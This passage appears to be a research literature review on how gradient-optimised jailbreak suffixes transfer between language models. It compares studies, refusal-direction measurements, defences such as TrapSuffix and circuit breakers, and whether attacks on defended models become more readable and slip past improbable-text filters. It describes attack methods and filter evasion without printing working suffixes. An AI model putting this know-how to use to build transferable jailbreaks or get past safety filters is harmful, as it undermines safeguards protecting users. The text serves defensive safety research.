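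These results can be reconciled because the two studies tested transfer differently. Meade and colleagues call transfer consistent if it reaches a majority of the other models, while Ball and colleagues tried each source on a single target. A source could do well against Qwen and still fail the stricter test. Meade and colleagues also say explicitly that they claim only that the search rarely finds transferable suffixes, not that none can exist.

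The number of suffixes a researcher makes also affects the chance of finding one that transfers. If one suffix in 50 transferred, making three would give about a 6% chance of finding one, and making 100 would give about an 87% chance. Meade and colleagues' search was also harder, because each of their suffixes had to work on 25 requests at once, while Ball and colleagues made each suffix for a single request.

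Neither result isolates the effect of safety training on the source model. Ball and colleagues compared Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, which are both safety-trained, since both went through preference optimisation. "More aligned" here mostly means harder to jailbreak. The two models also differ in size, developer and training data, and any of these differences could explain the asymmetry.

### Is Qwen just the easier target?

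Ball and colleagues also took suffixes made for one request and tried them on the other 99 requests in the same model. Qwen complied far more often than Llama 3.2 did. Their statistical model roughly estimates the chance of success for a typical suffix and request at 2.9% within Qwen and 0.14% within Llama 3.2. Average rates are higher because a few suffixes and requests succeed much more often than the rest. Better suffixes could explain part of the gap between the models, but the gap suggests that Qwen is much easier to attack.

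Writing out the comparison shows why two models aren't enough. Suppose the log-odds that a suffix made on model A works on model B are the sum of three numbers: how good A is as a source, how weak B is as a target, and how similar the two models are. Similarity is the same in both directions, so it cancels when one direction is subtracted from the other:

$$(\text{Llama}\to\text{Qwen}) - (\text{Qwen}\to\text{Llama}) = (S_{\text{Llama}} - S_{\text{Qwen}}) + (W_{\text{Qwen}} - W_{\text{Llama}})$$

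S is how good a model is as a source of attacks, and W is how weak it is as a target. A positive result could mean that Llama is the better source, that Qwen is the weaker target, or both. Testing more suffixes would make the left side of the equation more precise, but it wouldn't separate the two terms on the right.

Testing both sets of suffixes on a third model would separate the effect of the source from the effect of the target. In the invented example below, Llama and Qwen are equally good sources, but Qwen is a weaker target.

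| Suffixes made on | Tried on Qwen | Tried on Llama | Tried on a third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 10% | – | 4% |
| Qwen | – | 1% | 4% |

There is no difference between the sources on the third target, although Llama's suffixes seem ten times better on the first two.

The comparison needs several targets from different model families, because a single extra target could resemble one source model more than the other. For example, suffixes made on Llama might transfer better to a larger Llama model for reasons unrelated to safety training.

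Meade and colleagues came closer to this design by testing every suffix on the same 13 models. No suffixes made on preference-optimised models transferred nearly as well as those made on Vicuna models did to Guanaco-7B and Koala-7B. This is evidence that safety-trained sources are not generally better, though similarity between models may have helped Vicuna's suffixes transfer, because Vicuna and Koala were both trained on responses from larger chat models.

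*SoK* suggests that attacks transfer better from models with better safety training to models with worse safety training. This could be because the models with worse training are easier targets, even if safety training doesn't make a model a better source of attacks.

### How failed attacks affect the comparison

Counting or ignoring attacks that failed on the source model can reverse a ranking, as in the earlier example of a hard and an easy source. Ball and colleagues included suffixes that had failed on the model they were made on, which puts a hard source at a disadvantage because its suffixes fail more often. In a separate test on Llama 3.2 with 20 requests, ordinary suffixes succeeded in only 552 of 40,000 suffix-request pairs (1.4%).

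The counting rule therefore can't explain why the suffixes made on Llama did better. Counting only those that had worked on Llama would probably have increased their advantage. The easier target remains the more plausible explanation.

Meade and colleagues made three suffixes on Llama2-13B-Chat, but two of them produced no harmful responses from that model. The three suffixes raised the rate of harmful responses by an average of 4.0 points, so the third must have raised it by about 12 points, or three of the 25 requests. They therefore had only one weak suffix to test whether attacks that work on this model also work on others.

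This experiment shows that Llama2-13B-Chat is a poor source for an attacker, because most attempts to make a suffix on it fail. It gives much less evidence about how widely a strong suffix would transfer if someone found one. Short searches don't explain the failures, since Meade and colleagues ran on average more than three times as many search steps as Zou and colleagues had.

An attack that fails once on the source model can still work on that model. Ball and colleagues found suffixes that failed on the request they were made for but worked on other requests to the same model. Responses to the same jailbreak also vary by chance. When Angell and colleagues scored ten responses to each jailbreak from 0 to 1 for harmful, useful content, the scores for nearly one in five jailbreaks covered the whole range. Meade and colleagues took only one response per attempt, which can miss attacks that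 would work on another try.

### Comparing a defended model with its original

A cleaner way to study outgoing transfer is to make attacks on a model with and without a defence, then try both sets on the same other models. *TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) did this with Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Vicuna-13B. Its defence lightly fine-tunes the model to disrupt the search for suffixes. The search then tends to stall or produce suffixes containing recognisable tokens, which let the defender trace them.

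The targets were four open models and three commercial ones. The table gives the average success rate of suffixes made on each source before and after the researchers added the defence.

| Source | Open targets, original source | Open targets, defended source | Commercial targets, original source | Commercial targets, defended source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 20.8% | 8.0% | 15.0% | 10.7% |
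| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10.0% | 14.5% | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| Vicuna-13B | 16.0% | 7.8% | 2.0% | 3.7% |

The defence reduced transfer to all seven targets when Llama-3-8B was the source, but had no consistent effect with the other two source models. Llama-3-8B also had the highest transfer rates without the defence, so its rates could fall the most.

One target, Yi-1.5-9B, accounts for much of the change. Its rate fell from 47% to 11% for suffixes made on Llama-3-8B and from 48% to 15% for those made on Vicuna, but rose from 25% to 51% for those made on Qwen. Over the other three open models, the average fell from 12% to 7% for suffixes made on Llama-3-8B and from 5% to about 2% for those made on Qwen, and stayed at about 5% for those made on Vicuna. There were only 100 requests, so differences of a few points could be chance.

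These rates cover all attempts, and the defence also made attacks on the source model less successful. Du and colleagues report a success rate close to zero on the defended models, but they don't count a jailbreak as successful if they can trace it. If every harmful response counts as a success, the attack behind these results worked 91 times in about 300 attempts on the three defended models, compared with 208 times on the original models.

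The average transfer rate over all sources and targets was 12.8% for suffixes made on original models and 9.3% for those made on defended models. As in the invented example, the order reverses after a rough correction. Dividing each rate by the success rate on the source gives about 18% for the original models and 31% for the defended ones. Working suffixes from defended models may therefore have transferred more often, though there were fewer of them.

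That calculation pools three different models and assumes that suffixes that fail on their source model never work on others, which isn't strictly true. A proper test would track each suffix individually. The defence is also unusual because it is designed to change which tokens the search selects. Preference optimisation isn't designed to do this, so it could affect outgoing transfer differently.

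### The shift away from refusal

A suffix has to change something inside the target to make it comply. Ball and colleagues measured this change relative to the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average internal activations on harmful and on harmless prompts:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a^{\text{harmful}}_i - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} a^{\text{harmless}}_j$$

Each a is a list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for the last token of a prompt. The idea comes from Arditi and others (2024), who found that subtracting this direction makes a model refuse fewer harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

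Ball and colleagues call the shift away from refusal the "suffix push". For a request p and suffix s, it is

$$\text{push} = \langle a(p),\, v\rangle - \langle a(p+s),\, v\rangle$$

The angle brackets are a dot product, which grows as the activations point more strongly along v. A positive push means the suffix makes the request look less like something to refuse. For example, suppose v is (1, 0) and the activations are (3, 1) for the plain request and (1, 2) with the suffix. The push is 3 − 1 = 2. The activations have also moved by 1 at right angles to v, which Ball and colleagues call the orthogonal shift.

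They used logistic regression to estimate how success relates to the push, the orthogonal shift, and how strongly the plain request points along the refusal direction. Each coefficient in the table is the change in the log-odds of success when one of these quantities rises by one standard deviation and the other two are at their averages. Asterisks mark coefficients that are not statistically significant. The last column gives the share of variation in success that the measured quantities explain.

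| Suffixes made and tried on | Plain request's refusal | Push | Orthogonal shift | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | −1.29 | 3.05 | 0.29 | 69% |
| Vicuna | −4.85 | 3.45 | −0.78 | 50% |
| Llama 2 | −1.38 | 3.61 | −0.28 | 59% |
| Llama 3.2 | −0.18* | 1.06 | 0.53 | 19% |
| Llama 3.2, then Qwen 2.5 | −1.26 | 1.34 | 0.53 | 35% |
| Qwen 2.5, then Llama 3.2 | −1.64* | −0.99* | 1.59* | 4% |

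The push was positively related to success within all four models, and it had the largest coefficient in every model except Vicuna. For suffixes moved from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, the coefficient was 1.34, so each extra standard deviation of push multiplied the odds of success by about 3.8. That would raise a 1% chance of success to about 3.7%.

The orthogonal shift is a less reliable predictor of success. When Ball and colleagues tested it alone, it was positively related to success in every model. When the regression also included the push, the relationship became negative for Vicuna and Llama 2. Suffixes that move the activations a long way in one direction probably tend to move them in others too, so the shift may have been a proxy for the push.

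Similarity in meaning between two requests explained at most 4.8% of the variation in whether a suffix made for one would work on the other. A working suffix seems to act mainly on the model's tendency to refuse rather than on the topic of the request.

The last row of the table contains no useful information about what makes suffixes transfer from Qwen to Llama 3.2, because so few succeeded that the regression had almost nothing to fit. The estimated chance of success for a typical pair was less than one in a billion, which is not believable and results from having so few successes. The negative coefficient for push is not evidence that pushing Llama 3.2 away from refusal makes it refuse more.

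Even the informative row shows only which of Llama's suffixes worked on Qwen, not why Llama's suffixes as a group did better than Qwen's. The regression measures each push relative to its row's average, which removes any difference between the groups. Comparing the average push each set produces in the same target would be more informative.

These relationships are mostly correlations. Ball and colleagues checked one of them by rewording the harmful requests. Wordings that pointed more strongly along the refusal direction were harder to jailbreak, but the correlations were only −0.08 for Qwen and −0.18 for Llama 3.2, or about 1% and 3% of the variation.

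### Strength on the source and similarity to the target

The push is also specific to one model, so a suffix that pushes Llama 3.2 strongly away from refusal might do very little in Qwen. Angell and colleagues' comparison of 20 open models, covering 380 ordered pairs of source and target, is relevant to predicting whether the effect will carry over.

They define a jailbreak's strength on the source as the average of its ten response scores, and count it as successful on the target if the best of ten scores reaches at least 0.5. For each pair, they then calculated how well strength on the source ranks the jailbreaks by success on the target:

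$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr[\text{a successful jailbreak was stronger on the source than a failed one}]$$

The value is the probability that a randomly chosen jailbreak that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen one that failed. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every successful jailbreak was stronger on the source than every failed one. As described earlier, this value tended to be higher for more similar models.

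The similarity finding can't explain why transfer is better in one direction, because the similarity measure has the same value both ways and Angell and colleagues averaged the two directions of transfer before plotting them against it. Their 20 models included Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 3B, the same sizes that Ball and colleagues compared, but any difference between the two directions can't be seen in the average.

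"Source" also has a looser meaning in this experiment. Angell and colleagues measured the strength of the same known jailbreaks on every model and didn't make a new set on each source. The result therefore shows that a model can help pick out jailbreaks that will work on other models, but doesn't directly show that attacks made on that model will spread.

In a controlled experiment, Angell and colleagues found that increasing the similarity between two models made jailbreaks transfer better between them, so similarity seems to be a cause of transfer.

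They conclude that jailbreaks exploit flaws in representations that many models share, and don't succeed merely because safety training missed unusual inputs. They therefore recommend relying more on filters outside the model. The causal result supports this view.

Shared representations can't fully explain transfer, though. Saferpaca-7B and Llama2-7B-Chat share a base model and probably represent ordinary text similarly, but Meade and colleagues found that suffixes transferred well only to Saferpaca-7B. Safety training evidently changes how many attacks succeed, even when it leaves most of the underlying representations unchanged.

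### What the predictors imply for defended sources

Neither Ball and colleagues nor Angell and colleagues compared a model with a defended version of itself, so applying their results to defended source models is an inference. The literature search for this section didn't cover studies in which attacks made on circuit-broken or adversarially trained language models were tested on other models, so such studies may exist.

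If preference optimisation makes a source model respond more strongly to harmful requests, a suffix must push the model further before it complies. Fewer suffixes would then succeed, but those that did would be unusually strong. Whether they would also spread further depends on how much of the extra push carries over to other models. The search might instead find a suffix that exploits a quirk of the source model and produces a large push only on that model.

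Lin and colleagues found evidence that suffixes overfit to the model they were made on. A longer search on a harder model gives a suffix more opportunity to fit details that other models don't share. How well a jailbreak works on its source model is therefore most useful for predicting transfer when nobody tuned the jailbreak to that model, as with the fixed collection that Angell and colleagues used.

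To succeed against a model with circuit breakers, a suffix has to move the model away from refusal and also avoid triggering the redirection of harmful output. How far the suffix pushes the model away from refusal may therefore be the wrong quantity to measure. An undefended target has no redirection to avoid, so the attack's ability to avoid it would not help there.

Similarity between models leads to a different prediction for circuit breakers. Their training preserves the representations of ordinary conversations, so a circuit-broken model should remain close to its original by Angell and colleagues' measure. Attacks that succeed on the circuit-broken model should then transfer well to the original and to models like it. But the measure uses only harmless prompts, so it can't detect changes that appear only when the model processes harmful text. It may therefore overstate how similar the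 two models are under attack.

Transfer from R2D2 is harder to predict. Its developers didn't start from an existing chat model, so it could differ from other chat models even on ordinary text. If it does, and if transfer depends on similarity between models, jailbreaks made on R2D2 should transfer less well than those made on a model defended with a small adjustment. Heavy adversarial training had a comparable effect in image classifiers, where it made source models less similar to standard target models.

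Researchers could test all of these predictions with the design that Du and colleagues used, provided they make enough attacks to get a reasonable number of successes on the defended model. They would need to report transfer both over all attempts and among the attacks that worked on the source. They should also include the original model as a target, because the similarity account predicts the most transfer to it.

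### Are attacks on defended language models more readable?

Perturbations that fool robust image classifiers tend to look meaningful to people, so attacks that beat a defended language model might be easier to read. The literature search didn't cover this question for circuit-broken or adversarially trained models. The few published examples for preference-optimised models give little support to the idea.

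Meade and colleagues print examples of suffixes made on Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling models, which were all trained with preference optimisation. These suffixes mix code, punctuation and words from several languages, and look no more readable than those made on Koala, OpenChat and Vicuna. However, nobody rated them for readability, and there are too few examples to rule out a small difference.

Some of the recognisable words in the suffixes seem to affect the model's answers. In one case, Gemma-7B's harmful answers adopted a writing style that the suffix mentioned. But suffixes made on models without preference optimisation also contain ordinary words, so this isn't evidence that using a resistant source model makes attacks more meaningful.

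The lack of an effect may arise because preference optimisation does not search for gibberish suffixes, whereas adversarial training for images searches for the small changes that fool the model. Gibberish suffixes can therefore remain effective after preference optimisation, even if they become harder to find.

If the effect exists in language models, it should be easier to find in those trained directly against optimised suffixes, such as R2D2. R2D2's weakness to prompts rewritten in ordinary prose isn't evidence of the effect, because the language model that rewrote them could only have produced readable text. An unrestricted search on R2D2 might not find readable attacks.

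A fair test would run the same unrestricted search on a model with and without the defence, keep the suffixes that work, and ask people to rate them without knowing which model they came from. The raters should also see the responses, because a meaningful suffix can change the meaning of the request. In one example from Meade and colleagues, a Starling model was asked how to steal from a shop. It began as if it were going to comply, then gave advice on how to avoid theft.

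Training a model against adversarial suffixes might lead attackers to use readable jailbreaks instead, which transfer more evenly and usually get past filters for improbable text. Attacks developed on the defended model could then be harder to stop on other models.
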